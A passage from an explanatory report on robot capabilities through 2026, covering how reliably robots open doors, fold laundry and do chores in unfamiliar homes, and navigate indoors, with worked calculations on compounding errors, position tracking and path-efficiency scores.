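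To measure reliability, Calvert and colleagues had Alex repeatedly approach and open a laboratory door. It succeeded in all 11 attempts from the push side and all 12 from the pull side, but with so few attempts, the true failure rate on either side could still be as high as about one in four. All the attempts used the same door on the same night, and Alex stopped short of the doorway each time because it was walking too poorly for the team to risk repeating the full passage.

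Walking has been a weakness in other tests too. In July 2024, Nadia tried to go through three doors in a row and fell after opening the third. Alex kept falling at the break-room door until the team gave it a steadier pattern of steps. It could use that pattern only because the door had no closer.

The scripts can recover from some kinds of interference. During one run, a person pulled a door out of Alex's hand four times and then stood in the doorway. Each time, the software detected that the door was not where it should be and tried again. It then waited for the person to move. The run took 65 seconds.

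Schulze and colleagues provide better evidence about everyday use, because their robot worked in occupied buildings. It carried objects and messages around a three-storey care home with 24 apartments and a university office building. Each job involved at least one door and up to two lift rides. The robot completed 88.6% of 79 jobs in the care home and 80.0% of 40 in the office. A supervisor went with it and stepped in when it got stuck.

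The robot did better on doors alone, succeeding in 94.8% of 115 attempts in the care home and 88.1% of 42 in the office. But each door or lift ride on a journey adds another chance of failure. At the care home's rates, a job with two doors and one lift ride would succeed about 84% of the time if the failures were independent. The robot was also slow, averaging 1 minute 45 seconds per door in the care home and 2 minutes 7 seconds in the office. Each retry at a handle added at least 20 seconds.

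Many of the robot's problems began with a wrong estimate of where it or the door was. The network that located doors in the laser scans was less reliable when the robot was close to a door or inside its frame, because none of its training scans were taken from those positions. If the estimated position of the hinges shifted while the arm was moving, the hand followed the wrong arc and pressed too hard, and the software stopped the attempt.

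The robot also could not open self-closing doors, the hardest kind, so the success rates do not include them. It had only one arm, and its base could not move sideways, so it had to let go of the handle partway through opening a pull door.

### Training in simulation

A policy can practise on thousands of simulated doors without damaging real ones. DoorMan, a humanoid policy from 2025, learned this way and works from ordinary colour images. According to Calvert, it succeeded on 83% of attempts with real doors, which included push levers, pull levers and push bars. It took 15.4 seconds on average, faster than expert teleoperators using the same robot controller. However, its vision ran on a desktop computer, so the robot would stop working if it lost the connection.

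*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, is a more demanding test of whether training only in simulation is enough. Its developers generated 1.7 million simulated demonstrations of various tasks, using no recordings of real robots, and trained one policy only on opening doors. That policy opened 77.7% of doors in new simulated buildings. The team then tested it on a two-armed wheeled robot with three real pull doors, three times each. The robot grasped the handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two.

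The robot succeeded in 77.7% of attempts in simulation but in only two of nine in reality. Nine attempts are too few for a reliable success rate, but the gap is too large to blame only on the hardware faults that the developers say hampered the test. Faults occurred in five attempts, including both successes. In the other four, the robot never got hold of the handle: its base hit something twice, its arm reached its joint limits once, and it missed the grasp once. Two of the doors had their handles on the right, which was uncommon in the training data. On the third door, the robot grasped the handle every time.

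Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Video2DoorTraversal* by simulating the particular door they wanted to open. A person films the door with a phone, and software builds a 3D model with working hinges and a handle in the right position. An AI agent then writes a sequence of steps for getting through, such as gripping the handle, rotating it and pushing the door. The agent tests the sequence in simulation and, when it fails, works out why and revises it. The system then varies conditions such as friction, starting position and camera angle, and collects 200 successful runs, which are used to train a policy by imitation learning.

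In tests on five real push doors, a robot with wheeled legs and one arm got through in 169 of 175 attempts (96.6%), taking about 13 seconds on average. Replaying a movement from simulation worked 18.3% of the time, and a standard imitation-learning policy with the same camera inputs worked 65.7% of the time. Tang and colleagues improved on that policy by giving the network each camera's position relative to the robot's body and by training it to predict contact with the handle and how far the handle and door would turn.

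The team also took a policy trained on one door and tested it on three new ones. The robot got through in 25, 31 and 29 of 35 attempts per door, or 85 of 105 overall (81%). This is the clearest zero-shot result on real doors here, but the new doors were similar in structure to the original, and all of them opened by pushing. The number of doors matters more than the number of attempts, because even a thousand attempts on these three would give little evidence about a fourth with a different handle.

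### What each method needs for a new door

The success rates come from different robots and doors, so they can't show which method is best. It is more useful to compare how much work each method takes to prepare a robot for an unfamiliar door.

| System | Method | Preparation for a new door |
|---|---|---|
| Calvert and colleagues | Script | About two hours of an expert's work in two measured cases |
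| Schulze and colleagues | Script with a building map | The door's position, width and opening direction; a few hours to set up a whole three-storey building |
| Tang and colleagues | Simulation of one door | A phone video, 200 simulated demonstrations and training |
| *MolmoB0T* | Simulation of many doors | None |
| Physical Intelligence | Human demonstrations | Under nine hours of recordings for most Olympic tasks |

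The two-hour figure for IHMC's scripts depends on earlier work. Alex's first door took more than 11 hours over five days, while the team learned to work with the new robot. After that, an expert built a push-door script from scratch in just under two hours and spent almost as long adapting the existing pull-door script to the break room door. Software could mirror the script from right to left, but the expert had to adjust it at the door for the stiffer lever and the robot's walking.

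Scripts are easier to repair than learned policies, because the operator can see which step failed and change it on the spot. Calvert estimates that correcting a learned policy, such as the one that got stuck on the doorway, takes at least a day, since developers have to change the simulation and retrain. This comparison favours the system Calvert built, and it assumes an expert operator is available, which would not be true in a household that bought a robot.

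Demonstrations need less programming but more of a person's time with the robot. They also depend on earlier training. When Physical Intelligence used the same approach on a general vision-language model with no previous robot training, the model failed every Olympic task. Holson told Scientific American that such skills might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and estimated that each step towards generality takes about ten times more data (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*).

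Tang and colleagues' method automates most of the work. Letting the agent test its plans in simulation and revise them raised the success rate of its generated movements from 48.1% to 85.6%. This is a limited form of self-improvement. The system (the "learner" in Han and colleagues' terms) gains a lasting new skill from its own simulated attempts, but the procedure for testing and revising (the "improver") stays as its designers wrote it.

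*MolmoB0T* comes closest to what an open environment requires because it needs neither a video of the door nor two hours with an expert, which a robot in a stranger's house may not get. However, it also has the weakest results on real doors. For now, robots handle doors reliably mostly when they have been prepared for those particular doors.

### Locked, heavy, glass and crowded doors

A robot needs to respond differently to a locked door than to a stuck one. In 2008 a robot built by Jain and Kemp recognised a locked door in all six trials and got through unlocked ones in 21 of 24, after a person had pointed out the handle with a laser. The newer results include little about locks. When Schulze and colleagues' robot fails at a door three times, the door may be locked or the robot may be wrong about where it is, and a person has to find out which.

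Robots' performance on heavy doors is hard to assess because published success rates don't separate heavy doors from light ones. A fire door with a strong closer would combine the stiff handle and the sideways push that have each caused trouble for IHMC's humanoids. Sliding doors have had even less attention, and Calvert mentions one only as a hypothetical example of how a script could be adapted.

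Glass interferes with depth measurements. Tang and colleagues found that their estimates could be unreliable for doors with glass or reflective parts, so they added a second model to correct them. Alex's software could have a similar problem because it checks whether a door has opened by counting depth measurements where the open panel should be. A clear panel might produce so few that the software treats an open door as closed and tries to open it again.

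*Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) reports on a wheeled robot that deals with people in doorways. The robot gave way to a person blocking the door in 14 of 15 trials, and went through a door that someone was holding open in 13 of 15. The doors opened with a push button, so the robot did not have to handle the door and the person at the same time. People stood in the way or helped as planned, so the trials did not test a busy entrance, where people come from both directions while the door is already moving.

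## Household tasks: trained skills and unfamiliar homes

As with opening doors, robots do chores most reliably in places they have been prepared for. *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), an announcement from Sunday, which makes a mobile home robot called Memo, reports an experiment on folding clothes. The company trained a model on folding recordings from a limited set of places, with no broader training beforehand. The robot succeeded in 96% of attempts in those places and 14% elsewhere. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, but a gap of 82 percentage points is far too large to be chance.

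A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the robot had trained in that room. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 survey of autonomous robots for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that most demonstrations used robots trained for specific tasks in specific settings. They advise against assuming that a skill transfers to a new place unless someone has shown that it does.

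### Holson's household challenges

Doors were one of five categories in the challenges that Benjie Holson set in September 2025. The other four covered chores and small manual tasks:

| Category | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a man's dress shirt |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key |
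| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog poop bag | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge | Clean peanut butter off the robot's own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

Holson chose tasks that seemed just beyond what imitation learning could do. The operator who records the demonstrations can't feel how hard the robot is pushing, has little control over its fingers beyond opening and closing them, and can place the hand only to within about 1 to 3 cm. A towel can be folded despite these limits, because pinching and pulling is enough and a camera can show whether the grip has held. The limits seemed likely to matter much more for tasks involving keys and peanut butter.

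Holson expected the hardest events to take a year or more, and the dress shirt to take 3 to 10 years. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 events, according to Scientific American. The total in the company's account seems to be 11 only if it includes the orange, which its robot peeled with a metal tool, against the rules. A robot from the company Sunday rolled the socks.

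Training a robot to turn a sock inside out took about eight hours of demonstrations. A general vision-language model failed every event but made 9% progress on average, compared with 72% for Physical Intelligence's own model.

The company's policies had an average success rate of 52%, and the company describes them as "often not consistent". That rate is good enough for a contest in which one uncut video wins, and the company did not try to maximize it. The company also made the key task easier by having the robot pick the key up from a table, whereas Holson wanted a keyring dropped into its hand. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. The robot was about five times slower than a person.

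Holson later set a harder second round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, which includes catching a thrown egg, putting on a duvet cover and finding page 67 in a paperback while holding it. Another new event is cleaning up a large ketchup spill without leaving residue, added because commenters had complained that the robots in the first round waved sponges around without really cleaning. Four prizes from the first round were still open: the self-closing push door, the dress shirt, the orange to be peeled without a tool, and the key to be used with only the hand it was dropped into.

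### Hands without touch

In the same month as Holson's first challenges, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, published *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay arguing that human dexterity depends on touch. The skin of a hand has thousands of touch receptors, and people with numbed fingertips become clumsy at tasks such as striking a match. Videos of people at work don't record what their fingers feel, so Brooks expected robots trained on such videos to fall short of human dexterity.

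Holson started from a similar view and has partly changed it. On a visit to Physical Intelligence, Holson learned that its robots have no force sensors. Instead, wrist cameras close to the fingers show how things bend and squash. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera records the knife flexing and the bread giving way, and the model can estimate the pressure from those images. Holson had thought that both the sandwich and the key would require force sensing, and told Scientific American, "I wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators".

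The sandwich and the key are good evidence that a robot can do some delicate tasks without touch, but they are weak evidence against Brooks's claim about human dexterity because the robots were slow and failed about half the time. The unsolved tasks do not settle whether he is right either. Physical Intelligence's robot failed with the dress shirt because its gripper is too wide to fit inside the sleeve, which touch sensors would not fix. A fair test would train the same hand on the same task with and without touch readings.

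Developers disagree about which sensors to build in. Touch sensors are more expensive and delicate than cameras, and Holson describes both Physical Intelligence and Sunday as betting that a camera near the fingers will be enough. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a policy that uses both fingertip touch sensors and cameras in the head and palms.

### Simple tasks at 99%

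Robots do much better on simple tasks that they repeat many times. In April 2026 Generalist AI announced GEN-1, the predecessor of GEN-1.5, with an average success rate of 99%. The company first trained the model on half a million hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost sensing devices, with no robot data. It then added about one hour of robot data for each task.

Generalist AI gives separate scores for three tasks, comparing GEN-1 with its previous model, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 that learned each task from scratch:

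| Task | From scratch | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The older models' results on these three tasks average exactly the figures that the company publishes for them (19% and 64%), so the headline comparison probably uses only these tasks. GEN-1 was also faster, folding a box in about 12 seconds, compared with roughly 34 seconds for GEN-0 and π0 on identical boxes.

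In longer tests, GEN-1 folded more than 200 boxes and packed more than 1,800 blocks in a row without anyone stepping in. The robot may still have made and corrected mistakes during these runs. For example, when something bumped a metal washer out of position in its gripper, the robot could put the washer down and pick it up again, or use its other hand. Generalist AI warns that such improvisation may also lead the robot to do something its user doesn't want. The robot did not reach 99% success on some of the tasks the company tried.

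Businesses already pay for robots to do this kind of repetitive work. Rivière and Denain describe Dyna Robotics, whose robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. About 99% of the towels passed the quality check, and roughly 2,000 did not. A commercial laundry can easily tolerate these failures because a worker can refold a bad towel. In a 24-hour test, Dyna's robot folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate, at about 60% of human speed.

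Warehouse robots are further along. Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm, takes items out of storage pods and puts others in, including books and bags of sweets. It works in a zone without people and calls for a human when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Rivière and Denain interviewed roboticists and estimate that robots in such warehouses are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

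None of these robots has to cope with much novelty. Towels and napkins for commercial clients are simple and uniform, and warehouse operators can arrange the shelves to suit the robot. Vulcan handles a wide range of objects, but it can barely move from one spot.

### Figure's test in 30 rented homes

Figure carried out the largest test of chores in unfamiliar homes. In September 2026 Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent its humanoid robots to work in them "without any new training". The robots used a model called Helix 2.5. Junghwan Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary of Figure's report, gives the rules and the results:

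| Chore | Requirement for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold towels | Fold four towels and put them all in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidy the living room | Put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make the bed | Place two pillows and both corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, and spread the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
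| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure gave no partial credit. It also set time limits, such as one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

The test was zero-shot only for the homes and objects, because Figure had trained a separate policy for each chore on recordings from other places. It used the same three policies, unchanged, in all 30 homes. The toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the training recordings. An AI model checked for overlaps, and people reviewed its findings. The robots had to work with whatever sofas, beds and tables were in each home, and before each trial people scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding in no fixed pattern.

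Index is Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities, which contributors submit through a phone app. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that more than 44,000 people contribute each week and that 30 minutes of video arrive every second, or 43,200 hours a day. Every 1,000 hours contain 116 different environments and 1,146 different objects. Helix 2.5 learned first from Index and then from the chore recordings. Each of the three chores makes up at most 1.9% of Index, according to 爱范儿 (ifanr), in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

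The version without Index had the same network design, settings and chore recordings, but started from random parameters. (Figure's text gives its success rate as 9%, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%.) The comparison is therefore strong evidence that training on Index caused the improvement. It does not show that recordings of people are better than other kinds of preparation, because neither version started from robot data or a ready-made vision-language model, as π0.7 did.

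Another comparison suggests that the skills transferred. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, learned from data collected at the place where it would work. ifanr reports that Helix 2.5, with half as much chore data, succeeded as often in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 did at a single familiar site.

*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (极客公园 [GeekPark], 2026) describes how Figure tested whether more data would help further. The company trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the last. With each doubling, the models got better at predicting the robot's next movement, and the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. But Figure measured errors in predicted movements, not completed chores, so the trend doesn't show how much data it would take to get from 56% to 90%.

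The same article reports criticism from two people working on rival robots. Tony Zhao, the chief executive of Sunday, wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and noted that the robots failed nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoids, argued that the results show imitation learning does not generalise at all, since a system that generalises should work in a new place every time.

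Ensslen's standard seems too strict. The robots succeeded at least once in each of the 30 homes, and the model completed 56% of chores there, compared with 8% for the same network without Index, so it has clearly learned something that carries over to new homes. Zhao's objection is harder to answer, because a family that has to check every bed and basket saves little work. GeekPark's writer thought the homes looked like well-lit show flats. The rented homes were new to the robots, but an occupied home with children, pets and dirty dishes would be a harder test.

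### Folding clothes in unfamiliar rooms

Sunday's result looks far better. In tests published in July 2026, its ACT-2 model folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in unfamiliar rooms. Sunday collected no data in the test homes and used the same model throughout. The clothes included T-shirts, polo shirts, blouses, leggings and trousers, in sizes from XXS to 8XL, and started crumpled in baskets or piles. Sunday excluded socks and underwear, which people usually pair or sort instead of folding.

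Sunday's graders gave 74% of the completed folds five stars out of five, taking off one star for each kind of flaw, such as a sleeve sticking out by more than two inches. The average garment took 2 minutes 19 seconds, so a basket of 20 would take about 46 minutes, which is slow, but the owner doesn't have to be there.

The 14% in unfamiliar places came from a model without broad training. Sunday repeated the experiment with increasing shares of its pretraining data, which it records from people using its own sensing equipment:

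| Share of pretraining data | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Tests in familiar conditions show little of the extra data's benefit. A company that ran only those tests would have seen an improvement from 96% to 100% and might have stopped collecting data after the first batch.

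The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Elsewhere in the announcement, models trained on an eighth of the data succeed 44% or 76% of the time, depending on how Sunday selected the data. The company does not explain why these figures differ from the 90% in the table, but the tests probably differed. And with 50 attempts per figure, a model with a true success rate of about 93% could still get a perfect score.

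Broad training also lets the model learn new skills with less data. Sunday gave four copies of the model one demonstration each, every one showing a different way to fold. Each copy could then use its new technique on a garment that was not in the demonstration, although Sunday does not give success rates. To improve reliability, Sunday similarly retrains the robot on a small amount of data from the company's own premises when it fails repeatedly at something, and the improvement carries over to homes.

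### Why 56% and 99% can both be true

GeekPark concludes that Figure's and Sunday's results are not directly comparable because they counted trials differently. Each of Sunday's trials was a single garment, while each of Figure's laundry trials was four towels that all had to end up folded in a basket.

A rough adjustment is possible. If each item succeeds or fails independently with the same probability p, the chance of completing n items is

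$$P = p^{\,n}$$

At 99.1% per garment, ACT-2 would fold four in a row 96% of the time. Figure's 62% success rate for four towels corresponds to about 89% per towel. The number of items therefore explains part of the gap, but the per-item rates still differ, at 89% and 99%.

Time limits could explain some of the rest. Figure allowed three minutes per towel. Sunday did not count slow folds as failures, and more than a tenth of ACT-2's successful folds took longer than three minutes. But a towel is a much simpler shape than a blouse, which should have favoured Figure.

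Sunday concentrated on making one chore, laundry, dependable, while Figure worked on three quite different chores, two of which require the robot to move around the room while handling objects. Sunday argues that a robot that does everything with 60% reliability may be less useful than one that does a few valuable jobs well. Memo is also learning to vacuum, pick up toys and make coffee, but Sunday has not yet tested those skills the way it tested laundry.

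So 99% is a good estimate of how often ACT-2 can fold one ordinary garment in an unfamiliar room, and 56% is a good estimate of how often Helix 2.5 can finish a longer chore in an unfamiliar home. These figures don't show how well either robot would do the other's task.

### How errors add up over a chore

The same formula explains why robots that seem nearly perfect at individual movements still fail at housework. Most chores are long sequences. Clearing a table might take 20 steps, if each step means picking something up and putting it in the right place:

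| Success per step | All of 4 steps | All of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 12% |
| 97% | 89% | 54% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% |

A robot that gets 99% of its steps right still fails at nearly one in five 20-step chores. If Figure's chores each had 20 steps, an overall success rate of 56% would mean a success rate of about 97% per step. To finish 99% of such chores, the robot would need to get 99.95% of steps right, or all but one in 2,000, so its failure rate per step would have to fall by a factor of more than 50.

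This also changes the ranking of Figure's three chores. Tidying had the lowest success rate, at 40%, but the highest rate per item, because it involved about 14 toys and so works out at 94% per toy. The robot made the bed successfully 67% of the time, which works out at about 90% for each of the two pillows and two corners it had to place.

These figures hold only if failures are independent, and real failures often are not. If a robot can't reach a toy behind a particular sofa, it will fail in that room every time, however well it handles the other toys. The company can then prevent many failures by fixing one problem. An engineer can't see this from the average success rate per step, so a list of what went wrong in each home would be more useful.

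A robot can also retry a failed step. If each try works 90% of the time, one retry after a failure raises the success rate per step to 99%. Over 20 steps, this raises the chance of finishing from 12% to 82%, without any improvement in skill. Helix 2.5 can step back and change its stance when it is badly placed, and ACT-2 retrieves clothes that fall on the floor.

Retrying requires the robot to notice the mistake, and some mistakes are permanent. A robot can pick up a towel it has dropped and try again, but a dropped glass may break. Rivière and Denain give cooking as an example of a task where timing makes errors hard to undo.

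The chance of at least one failure also rises with the number of chores. At Figure's success rates, a robot asked to fold the towels, tidy the living room and make the bed in one visit would complete all three about 17% of the time, again assuming that each chore succeeds or fails independently. On the other visits, it would still get much of the work done.

### Other chores

The large tests of 2026 concentrated on cloth and toys, and the evidence for most other housework is thinner. In their February survey, Rivière and Denain judged that robots could fold basic laundry and tidy a bedroom reasonably well in controlled settings, with some evidence of transfer to new homes. They rated four other chores lower:

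| Chore | What robots had shown by February 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean a kitchen | Loading a dishwasher, adding detergent, wiping surfaces, washing a pan | One robot doing the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Carrying a bag out of a building, dropping one in an outdoor bin | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Picking up a can and pouring | Accuracy, and any test on unfamiliar plants |
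| Cook simple meals | Grilling meat, making a sandwich or an omelette | Pasta, salad, or learning a new recipe from a few examples |

Kitchens illustrate the difference between a new home and a new situation in a familiar home. Physical Intelligence had shown its robots cleaning up in kitchens outside their training data. But dried food is harder to remove than fresh food, and fitting a plate into a nearly full dishwasher takes more thought than fitting one into an empty dishwasher. Rivière and Denain found no tests of these variations. Figure's robot handled plates, bowls and glasses but not forks or knives.

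In cooking, people had often done much of the work before the robots started. Zippy's robot arms, which professional chefs use to cook meat on a hot plate, worked at about 60% of human speed, but people had already peeled and cut the ingredients.

Systems tend to score much lower on simulated benchmarks, where all of them get the same tasks, than in company announcements, where the company chooses the tasks. On 28 September 2026, the best success rate on the leaderboard of RoboDojo, one such benchmark, was 31%. Simulated objects don't behave exactly like real ones, so this is not an estimate of how a robot would do in a kitchen. But it does suggest that high scores on selected chores don't yet extend to a broad set of tasks.

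### Robots in homes and the people who steer them

Companies have started to offer robots to customers, but these robots do not always work autonomously. According to Rivière and Denain, 1X offered its humanoid, Neo, for 20,000 US dollars or 500 dollars a month, and had shown it watering plants, though it did not appear to be acting autonomously in that demonstration. Loki Robotics had run eight-hour cleaning shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, and said that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

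Remote help can make a robot useful before its policy is reliable. If a person takes over for the difficult 5% of a job, the robot may finish a chore it would otherwise have failed, and the recordings can serve as training data. But finished chores are then weak evidence of the robot's own ability. Judging that ability requires knowing how often the operators intervened, for how long, and whether they stepped in before or after something went wrong. Figure's rule of counting every safety intervention as a failure avoids part of this problem.

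Sunday said in July that it would place its Memo robot with families in a trial in the autumn of 2026. The trial would test the robot in conditions that a company cannot easily stage, such as a child taking clothes off the pile every day for months. At ACT-2's measured rate, a family that folds 50 garments a week would see about one failed fold every two weeks, if its home resembled those in the test.

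Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot able to do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability could reach a large consumer market even at a price of about $20,000. ACT-2 is more than 90% reliable at folding, but laundry also includes collecting the clothes, running the machine and putting everything away.

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. Holson attributes most of the remaining delay to reliability and safety. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride in one until 2024. Safety is a particular problem for humanoids because they have to move their legs quickly and forcefully to keep their balance, and they fall over if they lose power. Holson therefore prefers that robots used around people have a wheeled base with arms and a head.

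## Finding the way: navigation and where it fails

To do a chore in another room, a robot has to move over the ground without falling and know where to go. Researchers often test these two abilities separately, and a robot can be excellent at one and poor at the other. In *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025), a four-legged robot called Raibo leaped a gap of 1.3 m and crossed one of 2.5 m by using walls as footholds. But its estimate of its own position drifted so much that controlling it was nearly impossible, so its developers tracked it with motion-capture cameras instead. They also gave it a height map of the course in advance.

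### Position, map and path

Many indoor robots find their way with a chain of separate programs. Memmesheimer, Pavlichenko and colleagues describe one such chain, used by a two-armed wheeled robot from the University of Bonn, in *Adaptive Domestic Service Robotics through Foundation Models for Perception, Interaction, and Action*. The Bonn team won its league at RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots, in 2024 and came second in 2025.

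The robot first has to keep track of its position. It can count the turns of its wheels, but wheels slip and the small errors accumulate, which is known as drift. To correct for drift, the robot compares its expected position with sensor measurements, usually from LiDAR, which measures distances by timing laser pulses. Along a straight corridor, the calculation has two steps. The software first predicts the new position and how uncertain it is:

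$$x^- = x + u, \qquad P^- = P + Q$$

Here x is the old position, u is the distance the wheels indicate, P is the variance of the old position's error, and Q is the variance that the movement adds. The software then corrects the prediction with a measured position z, whose error has variance R:

$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x^- + K\,(z - x^-), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)\,P^-$$

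K is the weight given to the measurement, between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot starts from a known point and estimates from its wheel rotations that it has driven 10 m, with a typical error of 0.4 m (so Q is 0.16). The map shows a wall 20 m from the start. The laser measures 10.5 m to that wall, which puts the robot at 9.5 m, with a typical error of 0.2 m (so R is 0.04). K is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8, and the new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × (9.5 − 10) = 9.6 m. The typical error falls from 0.4 m to 0.18 m.

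After ten such stretches without correction, the typical error would be about 1.3 m, assuming the errors are independent. With a correction after each stretch, it stays at about 18 cm. A robot whose direction is off by two degrees also ends up 35 cm to one side after 10 m.

In an unfamiliar building, the robot has no map to correct its position estimate with. It has to work out its position from the same walls it is still mapping. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) estimates the map and the robot's position together. When the robot returns to a place it has already mapped, the software can measure how far the estimate has drifted and spread the correction over the whole loop. The Bonn robot makes its map this way. A second program then tracks the robot's position on the map by keeping many guesses at once and dropping those that don't fit the laser readings.

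Next, the software marks free space on a grid and gives cells near obstacles a high penalty. A planner called A\* searches for the route to the goal with the lowest total of distance and penalties. It always extends the partial route with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the total so far and h is an optimistic estimate of the rest, such as the straight-line distance. A controller then plans the next short stretch of motion, executes the beginning of it and replans with fresh readings, so the robot can steer around somebody who steps into its path.

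A robot makes a map from its own experience and keeps it to help on later journeys, so the map fits L1 on Han and colleagues' scale. The mapping program stays the same however many buildings the robot explores.

### From images and words to motion

A planner like A\* needs its goal as a point on a map, but people often describe the goal in words. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives "go to the chair beside the window" as an example of a request better suited to learned navigation.

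A learned navigation policy turns camera images into motion, much as a VLA does for a robot arm. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes several. ViNT, from 2023, learned from more than 100 hours of journeys by eight types of robot. OmniVLA learned from about 10,000 hours and accepts a goal as a position, an image, words or a combination. In NaVILA, which is for legged robots, a vision-language model issues commands such as "move forward 75 cm", and a separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning, moves the legs.

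Searching for a named object is harder than following directions, because nobody tells the robot which way to go. *Deploying Foundation Models for Embodied Navigation* (2026) identifies missing context as a basic obstacle. For example, a model may have learned that mugs are usually in kitchens, but this doesn't help much until the robot finds the kitchen.

Models built for robot arms do not necessarily navigate well. *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026) tested several in simulation, including π0.5 and GR00T. Both handled instructions that said "human" instead of "person", but only GR00T could find a chair described as "the object to sit on". Every model failed the tasks that required general knowledge of the world.

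### Success and path efficiency

In most tests of language-guided navigation, a run succeeds if the robot stops within a set distance of the goal, often 3 m. A robot that searches the whole building first gets the same credit as one that goes straight there. Researchers therefore also report success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ \ell_i)}$$

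N is the number of runs, S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest route, and p is the distance the robot travelled. Suppose a robot makes three runs with a shortest route of 10 m. It arrives after 10 m in the first run, scoring 1, and after 20 m in the second, scoring 0.5. It never arrives in the third, scoring 0. Its success rate is 67% and its SPL is 50%.

*Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports a 59.6% success rate and a 47.8% SPL (success weighted by path length) on RxR, a simulated test of following directions. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives an average efficiency of 80% for the successful runs, so their paths were roughly a quarter longer than necessary.

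Neither measure shows whether the robot stopped in a useful place. If the instruction is to leave the room, a robot that stops just inside the door is within 3 m of the goal and counts as a success.

### Directions in real buildings

Wang, Sheng and colleagues tested two systems on a wheeled robot in ten places it had never been in, including cafés, libraries, homes and a garden. CLASH builds a map with LiDAR and uses a panoramic image to pick points to drive to. JanusVLN uses one forward-facing camera and no map, and outputs small movements such as a 15-degree turn. Both systems received the same 100 instructions.

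| | CLASH (with a map) | JanusVLN (camera only) |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 66% | 61% |
| Success in real places | 51% | 22% |
| Success with step-by-step directions only | 63% | 21% |
| Success when the stopping place had to fit the instruction | 37% | 17% |
| Runs with a collision | 7% | 51% |

The third row is calculated from the published results. Thirty of the 100 real-world instructions were harder, such as "I'm feeling tired. Take me to the bed", whereas the simulated test uses step-by-step directions. On the 70 comparable instructions, CLASH did almost as well in reality as in simulation, so its fall from 66% to 51% comes mostly from the harder ones. JanusVLN's success rate fell by about two thirds even on the comparable instructions.

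Collisions explain much of why JanusVLN did worse than CLASH, because each one ended the run. Simulators often hide this problem by letting a robot slide along an obstacle and carry on. The result suggests that a robot in an unfamiliar building should have some direct way of measuring distance. It doesn't show that separate programs are better than a single network, since CLASH also had better sensors.

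Other recent tests give similar or lower figures. In *Embodied-Navigator* (2026), a system with no training on the real robot succeeded 60% of the time in meeting rooms, laboratories, halls and outdoor areas, compared with 49% and 53% for two competing systems. Its developers counted every takeover by the safety operator as a failure. In *FloorPlan-VLN* (2026), a robot that uses a building's floor plan completed 6 of 25 real-world runs (24%) averaging about 12 m, while a baseline model completed 2. The robot's success rate in simulation was similar, at 28.8%. A system can perform equally poorly in simulation and reality, so a small gap between the two doesn't show that a robot is good.

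### Stairs and rough ground

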